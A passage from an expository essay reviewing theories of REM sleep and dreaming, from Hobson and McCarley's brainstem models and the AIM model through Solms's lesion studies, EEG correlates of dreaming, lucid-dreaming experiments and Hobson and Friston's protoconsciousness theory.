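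Another result did not fit the model's equations. In the model, a REM period ends because REM-on cells excite REM-off cells. Experimenters tested this link by stimulating the giant-cell region while recording from serotonin neurons. Stimulation made the serotonin neurons fire much more when the cat was awake, somewhat more in NREM sleep and no more in REM sleep, when the model requires the link to work. Hobson and colleagues acknowledged that the model could not account for this.

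*Neural and Homeostatic Regulation of REM Sleep* (Park and Weber, 2020) describes a circuit that relies mainly on glutamate and GABA, the brain's most common excitatory and inhibitory messengers. Glutamate neurons in the pons produce the paralysis of REM sleep and help to sustain REM sleep itself. GABA neurons in the midbrain, just above the pons, inhibit these glutamate neurons. Mice have more REM sleep when the GABA neurons are silenced and much less when they are activated. The GABA neurons become less active during NREM sleep, are least active as REM sleep begins, and sharply increase their activity as it ends. Hobson and McCarley had found the same pattern in the locus coeruleus.

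The noradrenaline and serotonin cells share this pattern but seem to matter less. Activating either kind can reduce REM sleep. But silencing the noradrenaline cells does not increase it, and destroying the serotonin cells reduces it, the opposite of what the 1975 model predicts.

The evidence on acetylcholine is mixed. Using light to activate the neurons that release it makes mice more likely to pass from NREM into REM sleep, but does not make the REM periods longer. Silencing them has no effect on sleep. Yet mice that lack two types of acetylcholine receptor show no sign of REM sleep in recordings from the cortex. Park and Weber suggest that the brainstem may not need acetylcholine to generate REM sleep, but the forebrain may need it to enter that state. This would preserve a part of Hobson's theory that matters for dreaming, since he held that the forebrain assembles the dream.

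Many recent models also replace the predator-prey relationship with a "flip-flop" switch, in which REM-on and REM-off cells inhibit each other. The more active population suppresses the other, which reduces the inhibition it receives in return. The brain therefore spends little time between states, but the switch would stay in one position without a slower process to change it. That process is usually assumed to be a pressure for REM sleep that builds up between REM periods and falls during them. *Coupled Flip-Flop Model for REM Sleep Regulation in the Rat* combines a switch of this kind with a second one for sleeping and waking. Park and Weber caution that nobody clearly understands what determines when a REM period begins.

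The cells in Hobson's theory still appear in this work, but in a different role. *A three process approach for insomnia-like awakenings* describes a model of the 90-minute cycle in which the locus coeruleus and a raphe nucleus are among the groups of cells that promote waking.

### From brainstem signals to a dream

Hobson and McCarley (1977) extended their account of REM sleep to dreaming in *The brain as a dream state generator*. Their theory, which they called activation-synthesis, has four steps.

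1. The brainstem activates the forebrain. Its signals excite the thalamus, and the thalamus excites the cortex, until the cortex is about as active as in waking.
2. The brain is largely cut off from the world. Little information from the senses gets through, and signals from the lower brainstem inhibit the motor neurons of the spinal cord. The forebrain can issue a command to run, but the legs at most twitch.
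3. The brainstem supplies signals of its own. Bursts of activity called PGO waves travel from the pons to the geniculate nucleus of the thalamus and on to the visual cortex. Circuits for eye movement and balance are also active.
4. The forebrain compares these signals with stored memories and assembles a dream that fits them.

The signals in the third step have some order. When a sleeping cat's eyes move to the right, cells on the right side of its midbrain fire in bursts, and about 11 milliseconds later a PGO wave begins in the thalamus on the same side. Hobson and his colleagues suggested that these waves carry information to the visual system about where the eyes are moving, although there is nothing to see. For instance, if signals for a sudden eye movement coincided with signals for a loss of balance, the forebrain might combine them with an old memory into a dream of falling down the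 stairs at school.

Hobson then matched the physiology to features that most people's dreams share. The matches in this table come from the 1977 paper, the version Hobson and colleagues gave in 2000, and The New York Review of Books' account of his 1988 book *The Dreaming Brain*.

| Feature of dreams | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Vivid images | PGO waves excite the visual cortex while the eyes supply nothing |
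| A sense of movement | Circuits for movement and balance are active although the muscles are not |
| Bizarre changes of place, time and person | Brainstem signals arrive in irregular bursts that have nothing to do with the story so far |
| Poor memory of the dream | The noradrenaline and serotonin cells are almost silent, so the brain stores little |
| Lack of insight that it is a dream | The sleeper has no outside information to check the dream against, and the same chemical change weakens critical thought |

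This scheme is attractive because it explains why dreams are strange without a censor, and why they resemble one another in form although their subjects vary. But the physiological evidence came mostly from cats, while the dream reports came from people. Even in 2000, researchers could not confidently record PGO waves or directly measure the balance of these chemicals in humans. The theory was also much more detailed about activation than about synthesis. Irregular signals might explain why a dream jumps from a kitchen to a ship, but not how the kitchen scene holds together for several minutes.

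In Chalmers's terms, activation-synthesis explains the structure of an experience. It explains why dreams are visual and easily forgotten, but only assumes that an active forebrain has experiences.

### Did Hobson think dreams were meaningless?

Many readers concluded that Hobson considered dreams meaningless. In Solms's summary of the theory, acetylcholine prompts the higher brain to generate "meaningless" images. Hobson and McCarley encouraged this reading by describing the forebrain as "making the best of a bad job" with noisy signals from the brainstem (also quoted in Domhoff, 2004). They also called the causes of dreaming "motivationally neutral".

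Hobson and McCarley denied that ideas or wishes contribute to the "primary driving force" that starts a dream, but in their theory the forebrain makes the dream out of the sleeper's own memories. Two people whose brainstems sent identical signals would presumably have different dreams, and the differences could reveal something about each of them. In *An active, synthetic genius*, a British Psychological Society interview, Hobson described his dreams as "so laden with meaning" that he did not need to look beyond his detailed reports of them. He also said in a lecture that scientists should first identify what the brain alone explains, and then see what remains for a theory of dream meaning.

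Hobson rejected Freud's idea that dreams disguise forbidden wishes. Suppose an anxious man dreams that he has missed a train. A Freudian would ask what wish the train conceals. Hobson would say that the dream is about being anxious and missing a train, and that its odd details need no decoding. *The Dreaming Brain*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, found in the theory "a grand vision of the creative power of the human brain", which suggests that the theory did not treat dreams as meaningless noise.

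### Crick and Mitchison: dreaming in order to forget

Seven years before Crick and Koch set dreaming aside, Crick and the mathematician Graeme Mitchison published a theory of it in *The function of dream sleep* (1983). They accepted Hobson and McCarley's account of the brainstem signals and asked what the signals were for.

Crick and Mitchison began with a weakness of simple model networks that store many memories in the same connections. If the memories are too numerous or too similar, the network becomes overloaded and may produce far-fetched associations, fall into the same few states whatever the input, or respond to signals it should ignore. They compared these faults to fantasy, obsession and hallucination, and called the unwanted patterns "parasitic modes". They thought a cortex that keeps growing and learning was bound to develop them.

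They reasoned that such patterns could be removed by disconnecting the network from its inputs and outputs, stimulating it more or less at random, and weakening whatever connections became active. REM sleep seemed to provide the first two. For the third they proposed "reverse learning", in which a synapse that would grow stronger to store a memory grows weaker instead. They summed up the idea as "We dream in order to forget."

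Both theories explain why people remember so few dreams. Hobson held that the sleeping brain lacks the chemicals it needs to store them. Crick and Mitchison held that forgetting is the purpose of dreaming, so writing down dreams every morning would work against it. The explanations are compatible, but they give different reasons to be interested in dreams. Hobson treated a dream as a creation worth reading, while on Crick and Mitchison's theory it shows patterns that the brain is getting rid of.

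Crick and Mitchison's best evidence for reverse learning came from a computer simulation. The physicist John Hopfield and his colleagues had arrived at the idea independently, without thinking of dreams. In their idealised network, several hundred very small steps of unlearning made the stored memories more equally accessible and suppressed most of the false ones. Crick and Mitchison repeated the simulations and confirmed the result. They also pointed out that newborn babies may spend eight hours a day in REM sleep, compared with one and a half to two hours for adults, which makes sense if a growing brain forms many unwanted connections.

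These findings show that unlearning can help an artificial network, but they don't show that it happens in a sleeping brain. Discover Magazine notes that Crick and Mitchison admitted their theory would be very hard to test, and that the theory did not explain how a dream could weaken a memory. In 1983 they knew of no convincing reports of REM sleep in reptiles or fish, but Park and Weber report that researchers have since described similar states in reptiles and larval zebrafish. If these states share an origin with human REM sleep, REM sleep probably did not first evolve to tidy the mammalian cortex, though it could have acquired that function later.

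In Crick and Mitchison's theory, the experience of dreaming plays no part in what REM sleep does for the brain. They thought that most dreams never reach normal consciousness, and that REM sleep does its work whether or not the sleeper wakes and remembers a dream. Their theory could therefore be correct about why the brain needs REM sleep without explaining why dreaming involves experiences, such as the feeling of falling down the stairs.

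## Hobson's AIM model and the evidence from dream research

Activation-synthesis was a theory of dreaming in REM sleep. In 2000 Hobson and colleagues proposed a broader model that covered waking, every stage of sleep and abnormal states such as delirium. They called it AIM, after its three measures: activation, input source and modulation. The model represents the state of the brain at any moment as a point with the coordinates (A, I, M), and a night's sleep as a path through this space. Hobson held that a person's experience changes as the point moves.

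### The three measures

Activation is the brain's overall level of electrical activity. In the model, it determines how much information the mind can use, so a highly activated brain can have rich experiences whether it is awake or asleep. *The Ponto-Geniculo-Occipital (PGO) Waves in Dreaming* equates activation with the average firing rate of neurons in the brainstem. In people, researchers estimate it from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. Smaller, faster waves indicate higher activation.

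Input source is whether the brain is processing information from the senses or signals it generates itself. During REM sleep, PGO waves from the brainstem replace most sensory information. Researchers can record these waves directly in cats. In people they count rapid eye movements instead, because they think the same brainstem circuits drive both. *Minds and Brains, Sleep and Psychiatry*, a 2020 restatement of the model, cites activity in the human pons that coincides with the eye movements as evidence that people have PGO waves too. The count is of little use during waking, because people also move their eyes to look at things.

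Modulation is the balance of noradrenaline and serotonin against acetylcholine. It affects what the brain does with information, such as storing it or examining it critically. Researchers can compare the firing of the relevant cells in cats, but they cannot directly measure the balance in a sleeping person, so they infer it from animal experiments, the effects of drugs and the stage of sleep. Inferring it from the stage of sleep leads to a circular explanation. If the only evidence that a sleeper has little noradrenaline is that they are in REM sleep, low noradrenaline cannot be an independent reason why people forget their REM dreams.

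### A night's path

Someone lying awake in bed has high activation, takes in information from outside and has plenty of noradrenaline and serotonin. As they fall asleep, activation drops, the senses lose their influence, and the cells that release noradrenaline and serotonin fire more slowly. Activation is lowest in deep NREM sleep, when the brain processes little information from outside or from within.

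Activation then rises again, as it would if the sleeper were waking up. But the noradrenaline and serotonin cells keep slowing towards silence, acetylcholine increases, and the brain begins to supply its own input, so the path leads to REM sleep instead. It loops back through NREM sleep and returns to REM sleep about every 90 minutes. Later loops include less deep sleep and more REM sleep.

Waking and REM sleep have similar levels of activation, so Hobson needed the model's other two measures to explain why a dreamer sees things that are not there, accepts them and then forgets them.

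| State | Activation | Input source | Modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | High | Mostly outside | Plenty of noradrenaline and serotonin |
| Deep NREM sleep | Low | Little from either source | Intermediate |
| REM sleep | High | Inside | Acetylcholine dominates |
| Lucid dreaming | High, with more activity at the front of the brain than in ordinary REM sleep | Mostly inside | Presumably between REM sleep and waking |
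| Delirium | Variable | Largely inside, although the person is awake | Shifted towards acetylcholine |

A patient who becomes delirious after suddenly giving up alcohol may be disoriented, see things that are not there and remember little of it later. Dreams share these features, so Hobson placed delirium near REM sleep in his model. But drugs that block acetylcholine, such as atropine, can also cause delirium, even though according to the model they should move a person away from REM sleep. A single scale for the balance of brain chemicals cannot easily account for both kinds of delirium.

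Doctors have also applied the model to Parkinson's disease. *Causes of visual hallucinations in Parkinsonʼs disease* explains that in dim light, weak input from the eyes can make a patient mistake one object for another, and stronger internal images can make a patient see dreamlike scenes while awake. In a group of 84 patients, about a third of whom had hallucinations, the relevant factors included poor vision, cognitive impairment and a disorder in which people act out their dreams. The model conveniently organises these factors, but doctors could have expected all three without it.

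### Dreams outside REM sleep

Early researchers thought that people seldom dreamed in NREM sleep. Current figures in *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) show that sleepers recall an experience after about 85% of awakenings from REM sleep and 40 to 60% of awakenings from NREM sleep. These figures include any recalled experience, even a single image or a passing thought, so they are higher than they would be for dreams with a story.

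These figures are a problem for AIM because a person in deep NREM sleep has low activation and little input, yet may be dreaming. Hobson and colleagues replied that reports from REM and NREM sleep differ clearly in quantity, even if both contain dreams. NREM dreams do tend to be less vivid and detailed. But Wong and colleagues note that dreams at sleep onset can be as vivid and bizarre as REM dreams, though shorter, and that towards morning REM and NREM dreams may be impossible to tell apart.

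Hobson also replied that NREM dreams come from hidden REM processes, which sleep researchers call "covert REM", an argument Domhoff (2005) discusses. A technician scoring a sleep recording looks for rapid eye movements and a loss of muscle tone, and may label a period NREM because one of these is missing. *Recurrent Hippocampo-neocortical sleep-state divergence in humans* gives this idea some support. Electrodes inside people's brains showed that the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, can be in REM sleep when the cortex is not.

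That result helps Hobson explain NREM dreams but complicates his model, since a brain whose parts are in different states does not correspond to one point in a three-dimensional space. The people in these recordings also did not report dreams at the moments when the two structures diverged, so the link with dreaming is still a guess.

Wong's group suggested that some NREM dreams might instead come from "covert wake". They ran recordings from just before awakenings through a program that estimates how much a stretch of sleep resembles each stage. NREM sleep looked more like waking when it ended in a dream report than when it ended in a report of nothing. Hobson could accept covert wake as a rise in activation, but it would not be a hidden form of REM sleep.

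### Patients who stopped dreaming

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms challenged Hobson with evidence from brain damage. Between 1985 and 1995 he asked 332 patients at hospitals in Johannesburg and London about their dreams. The Scientist's *Perchance to Dream* reports that he identified two regions that seemed critical for dreaming. One is the junction of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, which supports mental imagery. The other is a bundle of nerve fibres low in the frontal lobes, near the middle. Domhoff points out that surgeons who performed lobotomies in the mid-twentieth century cut the same fibres, which probably explains why their patients stopped dreaming.

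Neither region generates REM sleep. In *Dreaming and REM sleep are controlled by different brain mechanisms* (2001), Solms argued that the brainstem can produce a dream only through a second mechanism in the forebrain, which probably depends on dopamine. The frontal fibres carry dopamine from the midbrain to areas involved in motivation. Solms also noted that L-dopa, a drug the brain turns into dopamine, can make dreams more vivid without a matching change in REM sleep. On his account, REM sleep is one of several triggers for the forebrain mechanism, which would explain why people also dream outside REM sleep.

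Patients who say they no longer dream may only have stopped remembering their dreams, but one later case makes this less likely. Live Science's *Where Dreams Are Made, Really* describes a woman who stopped dreaming after a stroke damaged part of her visual cortex. Doctors recorded her sleep and found normal REM periods, but she reported no dreams even when they woke her during one. She had no memory problems while awake. This is good evidence that REM sleep is not sufficient for dreaming, though the damage was not in the frontal region on which Solms based his dopamine proposal.

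Showing that people can dream without any REM sleep is harder, because damage to the pons that is large enough to abolish REM sleep often leaves the patient unconscious or unable to answer questions. Solms's patients therefore show that dreaming requires the forebrain, but not that it can occur without the brainstem.

Hobson could accept much of this, because he had already proposed in activation-synthesis that the forebrain assembles the dream. Damage to the forebrain could prevent the synthesis while signals from the brainstem continued. But AIM has no measure for dopamine, and its measure of activation does not distinguish between parts of the forebrain, although brain scans suggest that it should. Domhoff reports that some areas become active again in REM sleep while others stay quiet, in a pattern that matches Solms's findings. Hobson and Solms argued in journals and books for years,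 and Domhoff concluded that both were mistaken in their most important claims about dreaming.

### A signal at the back of the cortex

If the overall state of the brain does not determine whether someone is dreaming, activity in particular regions might. In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) looked for such activity by comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep within the same sleep stage. Tononi, who devised integrated information theory, was the senior author. The researchers recorded sleepers with 256 electrodes, woke them with an alarm many times a night and asked what they had just been experiencing. Sleepers could describe an experience, report one whose content they could not recall, or report none.

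In one experiment, the researchers woke 32 people 233 times. In another, they trained seven people to report their dreams and woke them 815 times. When people reported an experience, slow waves of 1 to 4 Hz had been weaker at the back of the cortex in the 20 seconds before waking than when they reported none. During slow waves, groups of neurons repeatedly stop firing together, which disrupts communication between brain areas. The difference appeared in both NREM and REM sleep, though the REM comparison included only ten people because sleepers who wake from REM sleep nearly always report an experience.

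The slow waves were also weaker before people reported having dreamed but could not recall the dream. This suggests the signal reflects having an experience and not just remembering it. Dreams with faces were associated with more fast activity near an area that responds to faces in waking life, and dreams with speech were associated with more fast activity in an area for understanding language. The findings about dream content were statistically much weaker, since the tests of individual areas only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

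In the third experiment, a computer monitored the back of the cortex in seven new people during NREM sleep and triggered an awakening when the activity crossed a threshold. Its predictions that the sleeper would report a dream were right 33 times out of 36 (92%), and its predictions of a report of no experience were right 21 times out of 26 (81%), for an overall accuracy of 87%. Guessing "dreaming" every time would have been right 61% of the time. The result is impressive, but accuracy would probably be lower at a randomly chosen moment of the night, because the computer could wait for a clear signal.

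The study by Siclari and colleagues is a more serious problem for AIM than NREM dreams alone. Acetylcholine is high in REM sleep and low in NREM sleep, but the study found much the same signal of dreaming in both. So the chemical balance does not seem to determine whether someone is dreaming. Overall activation does not seem to determine it either, because the back of the cortex can be active while slow waves continue elsewhere.

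Robert Stickgold, who co-wrote the AIM paper with Hobson, thought that Siclari and colleagues went too far in saying that a restricted region at the back of the brain supports consciousness. In The Scientist's article *Scientists identify more precise neural correlates of dreaming*, he compared this to explaining how people sign their names by referring to the thumb and index finger and ignoring the brain. His warning is reasonable, since a region's activity can differ between dreaming and dreamless sleep without that region producing dreams on its own. But it does not help AIM, which has no measure that distinguishes the two states.

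### Does the signal hold up?

Siclari and colleagues analysed their data unblinded, knowing which recordings came before a dream report. In *The Dream Catcher experiment*, Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020) avoided this by having one team collect the recordings and reports and another analyse the recordings without the reports. The second team found no reliable marker of dreaming in the strength of the EEG at different frequencies. In *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, Ruby (2020) argues that nobody can yet tell from physiology whether a sleeper is dreaming, except during lucid dreams, which are rare.

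Other measures have given mixed results. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* tested whether the EEG signal at the back of the head is less predictable when people dream. The signal's complexity changed with sleep stage, but in 99 awakenings from a lighter stage of NREM sleep, it did not differ between dreaming and dreamless sleep. A measure can thus track the states that AIM describes without detecting dreams.

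*EEG microstates of dreams* divides the EEG into patterns that each last a fraction of a second. In the NREM sleep just before people reported dreams, a pattern from the middle of the frontal lobes was more common and one from the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, was less common. This may not contradict Siclari's result, although it appears to. Strong electrical activity in NREM sleep often comes from slow waves, so less of it at the back could mean that the neurons there were more active.

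Sleepwalkers can walk and talk while much of their brain is still in NREM sleep. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, interviewed people immediately after such episodes. Participants recalled an experience after 56% of the episodes, had a sense of one but no content after 25%, and reported nothing after 19%. Experiences followed activation at the back of the cortex and large slow waves at the front, much as in dreams. This makes it more likely that the signal is real, but it is not independent confirmation because Siclari was also the senior author of this study.

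The DREAM database, which Wong, Herzog and colleagues released in 2025, should help settle the matter. It combines 20 sets of recordings with reports from 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. One of its first results is hard to reconcile with AIM. After allowing for differences between studies and between people, the researchers found that the odds of reporting an experience were higher in REM sleep than in the middle stage of NREM sleep, but highest at the onset of sleep, when activation is falling and the REM cells are not yet dominant. Some of these experiences were probably only drifting thoughts, but AIM is meant to explain those too.

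The researchers also trained programs to distinguish dreaming from dreamless sleep, using recordings from six of the studies. They measured how often a program gave a higher score to a recording that ended in a dream report than to one that ended in a report of nothing. Guessing would achieve 50%. The best program achieved about 59% for NREM sleep and 70% for REM sleep, far less than Siclari's result might suggest.

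The two results are not directly comparable. Wong's group could use only the three electrodes that all six studies shared, and only one of these was at the back of the head, whereas Siclari's group had 256 electrodes and chose when to wake people. Wong's weaker result still shows that nobody has a general-purpose dream detector. The 2025 review *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* also reports that researchers have not agreed on the neural correlates of dreaming.

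### Lucid dreaming

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows they are dreaming. *Lucid dreams from reactivating mindfulness during REM sleep* (2024) cites an estimate that 55% of people have had at least one and that 23% say they have one every month. These dreams are a useful test of AIM because the dreamer keeps REM imagery but regains the insight that the chemistry of REM sleep supposedly takes away. Hobson thought that during a lucid dream the brain moves part of the way back towards waking. *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* calls lucid dreaming a "hybrid state" in which waking and dreaming consciousness are both present.

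Since the late 1970s, researchers have asked lucid dreamers to signal by looking left and right twice, which works because the paralysis of REM sleep spares the eye muscles. Ursula Voss, Hobson and two colleagues used this method in *Lucid dreaming* (2009). They trained six students and recorded them with 19 electrodes on up to five nights each, but only three had lucid dreams in the laboratory. Activity at around 40 Hz was stronger in those dreams than in ordinary REM sleep, especially over the front and sides of the head. Lucid dreaming thus seemed to be the mixture of waking and REM sleep that Hobson expected, and the stronger activity was at the frequency that Crick and Koch had once linked with awareness.

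The signal may have come from the eyes. Just before the eyes jump, their muscles produce a small electrical spike, which electrodes at the front and sides of the head can pick up as fast activity. Lucid dreamers move their eyes more than other dreamers, so they produce more spikes. BIAL Foundation's *Are lucid dreams a mixture of sleep and wakefulness?* describes a study by Benjamin Baird, Tononi and Stephen LaBerge that tested this explanation. The study's title states their conclusion that lucid dreaming occurs in activated REM sleep, "not a mixture of sleep and wakefulness".

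Demirel, Gott and colleagues (2024), in *Electrophysiological correlates of lucid dreaming*, report that the 40 Hz difference disappeared when they properly removed the spikes. They pooled 44 recordings of 26 people from several laboratories and developed a way to remove the spikes even from recordings with few electrodes. At the scalp, they found few reliable differences between lucid and ordinary REM sleep. When they estimated where in the brain the signals came from, they found that lucid REM sleep had weaker activity at 12 to 30 Hz in areas on the right, including one involved in the sense of one's own body, and stronger activity at 30 to 36 Hz in the left temporal lobe.

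These findings need confirmation. The researchers had no specific hypotheses, and one person contributed 13 of the 44 recordings. In PsyPost's article *Lucid dreaming sparks complex brain connectivity rarely seen in sleep*, Demirel said the work was almost entirely exploratory. The article also reports that the signals were more complex than in ordinary REM sleep but less complex than in waking, which fits Hobson's idea of an intermediate state. But even if the brain is closer to waking in its general level of arousal, that may not be what gives the dreamer insight.

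Voss and Hobson's second line of evidence came from a 2014 experiment in which they and their colleagues passed weak alternating currents through sleepers' heads. They reported more self-awareness in dreams when the current was in the lower gamma range. Voss and Hobson later concluded that this kind of activity is "a necessary condition" for such awareness. The experiment does not establish that, because adding gamma activity can show at most that it helps. To show that it is necessary, they would have to suppress it and find that lucidity disappeared. The sleepers also rated their own dreams on questionnaires, and *Pre-sleep treatment with galantamine stimulates lucid dreaming* warns that higher ratings for qualities such as control and clear thinking do not by themselves establish that someone was lucid.

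### Talking to dreamers

Lucid dreamers can answer questions as well as signal. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) combines experiments in which four laboratories put questions to 36 sleepers. One, a 19-year-old American, had previously had only two lucid dreams. After he signalled that he was lucid, the experimenters asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes from left to right twice, and he gave the same answer when they repeated the question.

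The researchers tried this 158 times with dreamers who had signalled that they were lucid.

| Response | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Correct | 18.4% |
| Ambiguous | 17.7% |
| Incorrect | 3.2% |
| None | 60.1% |

The 29 correct answers came from six people and were very unlikely to be accidental, because the researchers recorded only one correct answer in 379 attempts without any sign of lucidity. Independent experts unanimously agreed that the person was in REM sleep for 26 of the 29.

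These answers show that outside information can enter a dream without ending it, so internal and external input are not strict alternatives. The dreamers also remembered instructions from before they fell asleep and did arithmetic, both of which the chemistry of REM sleep is supposed to make difficult. Hobson's model could accommodate this if lucid dreamers had more noradrenaline and serotonin than other dreamers, but nobody can measure whether they did.

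Sleepers who are not lucid can sometimes respond too. *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli* reports that people with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep and frequent lucid dreams, could respond to spoken words by contracting facial muscles. In lucid REM sleep, their EEG before a word did not differ between words they responded to and words they did not. *How sleeping minds decide* (2026) also studied decisions about words during naps. It counted all the REM sleep in a nap as lucid if the person had signalled and later reported a lucid dream. This may count too much sleep as lucid, because dreamers can lose their insight from one moment to the next, as Konkoly and colleagues note.

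The conversations also exposed a weakness in almost all dream research, which is that it relies on what people remember after waking. One man answered "4" to the question "4 minus 0", but after waking he said he had heard "4 plus 0". Others forgot the exchange altogether. If people can misremember an event from minutes earlier, some who report dreamless sleep probably dreamed and forgot it, and EEG analysis cannot fully correct for that.

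### Making dreams lucid on purpose

Researchers would learn more about lucid dreaming if they could produce it reliably. In Konkoly's study, participants signalled lucidity in 26% of sessions. One method is to teach people to associate a sound with checking whether they are dreaming, then play the sound during REM sleep. *Light, Sound, and Lucidity Signals* (Bukhari, 2020) failed to replicate an earlier success with this method in morning naps. BrainFacts' *The Fascinating Neuroscience of Lucid Dreaming* quotes Baird's estimate that only about one person in 1,000 has lucid dreams regularly without trying.

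Galantamine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, has given better results. LaBerge, Baird and a colleague published the double-blind trial in 2018. In it, 121 people woke in the night, took a capsule and practised a technique for becoming lucid before going back to sleep. They reported a lucid dream on 14% of nights with a placebo, 27% with 4 mg of the drug and 42% with 8 mg.

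This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the modulation scale. More acetylcholine should move a sleeper further from waking and make insight less likely, but it made lucid dreams more common. Hobson could reply that insight depends on noradrenaline and serotonin, or that galantamine also increased activation. He could also point out that acetylcholine is plentiful in waking and helps people pay attention. These replies are plausible, but accepting any of them means giving up the idea that one balance between two groups of chemicals determines how well a dreamer thinks.

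### What AIM can still describe

AIM remains a good summary of how waking, deep sleep and REM sleep differ on average. *Dreaming, Mind-Wandering, and Hypnotic Dreams* notes that the model has been extremely influential in research on dreams, hallucinations and hypnosis, though critics object to its focus on REM sleep. *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* compares a computer model with recordings from people and macaques. The states lie roughly where two of AIM's dimensions would place them. Anaesthesia and deep sleep occupy one region, and waking and dreaming lie in different directions from it.

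Activation is the most secure of the three measures, because an EEG can distinguish deep sleep from waking. Input source reflects that sleepers are mostly cut off from the outside world, though it must allow for exceptions. Modulation plausibly explains why people forget dreams and accept absurd ones, but the evidence for it comes largely from animals, which cannot describe their dreams.

None of these measures shows whether a particular sleeper is experiencing anything. Two people in the same stage of NREM sleep may have nearly the same coordinates even though one is dreaming and the other reports nothing. Hobson could accommodate Siclari's result by giving each area of the cortex its own level of activation, but he would then have to specify which areas matter for experience.

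## Hobson's later theory of dreaming and his answer to the hard problem

The AIM model describes how the brain changes over a night, but it does not explain what REM sleep is for. In *REM sleep and dreaming* (2009), Hobson proposed that REM sleep prepares the brain for waking consciousness, an idea he called protoconsciousness. He then developed it into a mathematical theory with the London psychiatrist and neuroscientist Karl Friston. In the same years, he arrived at an answer to the hard problem.

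### A virtual world before birth

Hobson distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Primary consciousness consists of perception and emotion, and he thought most mammals have it. Secondary consciousness depends on language and includes abstract thought, deliberate choice and awareness of one's own awareness. Waking adults have both, while dreaming involves mostly primary consciousness.

*Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, which Hobson wrote with Friston and Charles Hong, includes a dream of his own from 2011. He was in a large apartment, watching a series of executions that he had arranged, and felt satisfied that they were going so well. He did not know who the victims were and never suspected that he was dreaming. Then he began to worry about the police. He found a badly made rifle in his hands and reasoned that he could take it apart and hide the pieces, but that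 the police would look under the mattresses. This reasoning involves planning, so the dream had some secondary consciousness. Hobson accepted that waking and dreaming differ in degree.

Hobson's proposal starts from when REM sleep is most abundant, which is before birth and in early life, when a person has the least to dream about. By one estimate, a fetus at 30 weeks of pregnancy spends all its time in a state like REM sleep. REM sleep falls steeply after birth, but children do not seem to have adult-like dreams until between the ages of five and eight. Hobson concluded that REM sleep must do something for the brain before it produces dreams. His account has five steps.

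1. The brainstem activates the forebrain of the fetus, which receives very little information from outside.
2. Inborn circuits for movements such as walking become active, and the brainstem informs the visual system about movements of the eyes.
3. This activity gives the brain a simple model of a body that moves through space and has emotions. Hobson called the imaginary agent in the model a "protoself".
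4. After birth, information from the senses corrects the model during waking, and REM sleep goes on running it for the rest of the person's life.
5. During childhood the person becomes aware of what the model generates in sleep, and dreaming begins.

The name "protoconsciousness" is misleading, because in Hobson's theory REM sleep at first involves no awareness. Hobson meant a way of organising the brain that consciousness later depends on, whereas Hameroff and Penrose used "proto-conscious" for an ingredient of experience that they thought exists throughout nature.

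### Evidence for and against protoconsciousness

The best physiological evidence comes from recordings of PGO waves in cats. Hobson and Friston (2012) point out in *Waking and dreaming consciousness* that the cells behind these waves fire just before the eyes move in both waking and REM sleep, but are about six times as excitable in REM sleep. The brainstem therefore signals upcoming eye movements to the visual system most strongly in REM sleep, when there is nothing to see. This supports the idea of an internal simulation, though recordings from adult cats cannot show that the simulation helped to build the brain.

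Studies of young animals are more relevant to that claim. Kittens have much less REM sleep after their eyes open, perhaps because vision takes over a job that REM sleep had been doing. Experiments that deprived young rats of REM sleep also suggest that the visual system needs the brain activity of REM sleep to develop properly. But it could need that activity even if the brain contains no virtual world or protoself.

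In *Hobson-McNamara Dialogues on "Conscious States"*, Hobson and the neuroscientist Patrick McNamara (2020) discuss people born without a limb who dream of having an intact body. McNamara thought such dreams were hard to explain if dreaming simulates what the senses and muscles do. Hobson thought they were some of the best support for his theory, because the brain's circuits for movement are intact even if the limb is missing. The dreams would fit an inborn model of the body, but people born without a leg could instead have learned the model from a lifetime of watching others walk.

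In 2013 Hobson suggested that lucid dreaming was perhaps the most convincing evidence for protoconsciousness, because it seemed to combine ordinary REM sleep with the frontal brain activity of waking. The recordings he relied on are now much weaker evidence, since electrical spikes from the eye muscles can explain the 40 Hz difference between lucid and ordinary REM sleep.

Some antidepressants are a problem for the theory because they suppress REM sleep for long periods without any obvious harm. In some experiments, people given such drugs became better at learning skills. Hobson and Friston suggested that the drugs replace the function of REM sleep by boosting noradrenaline and serotonin, which the brain otherwise restores by resting the cells that release them. This is possible, but it rules out what looked like a good test of the theory. A fairer test would be of early development, when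 Hobson thought REM sleep mattered most. If animals with no REM sleep from before birth grew up to see and move normally, his main claim would be wrong. Damage would be hard to interpret, because preventing REM sleep also causes stress.

Hobson also connected REM sleep with warm blood. Rats that went without sleep for weeks lost weight however much they ate, could no longer control their temperature and died. He believed that only mammals and birds have REM sleep, which are also the animals that keep their bodies warm and have complex brains. Later reports of similar states in reptiles and fish weaken this connection.

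Hobson told McNamara, "I regard proto-consciousness as a fact, not a theory." REM sleep is abundant in early life, but Hobson's claim that it provides a virtual world on which waking consciousness develops is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is still indirect.

### A model that runs by itself

In the nineteenth century the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is unconscious inference, meaning that the brain works out what is probably causing sensory signals. Friston had turned this idea into a general theory of the brain, and he and Hobson applied it to sleep as follows.

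1. The brain contains a model of the world, stored in the connections between neurons, which predicts what the senses will deliver.
2. The difference between the prediction and the actual input is the prediction error. The brain can reduce it by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the input through movement.
3. Some errors deserve more weight than others, as when a person trusts a clear view more than a glimpse in fog. During waking, noradrenaline and serotonin give errors from the senses a large influence.
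4. In REM sleep the cells that release these chemicals are almost silent. Errors from the senses lose their influence, while acetylcholine strengthens signals at intermediate levels of the cortex.
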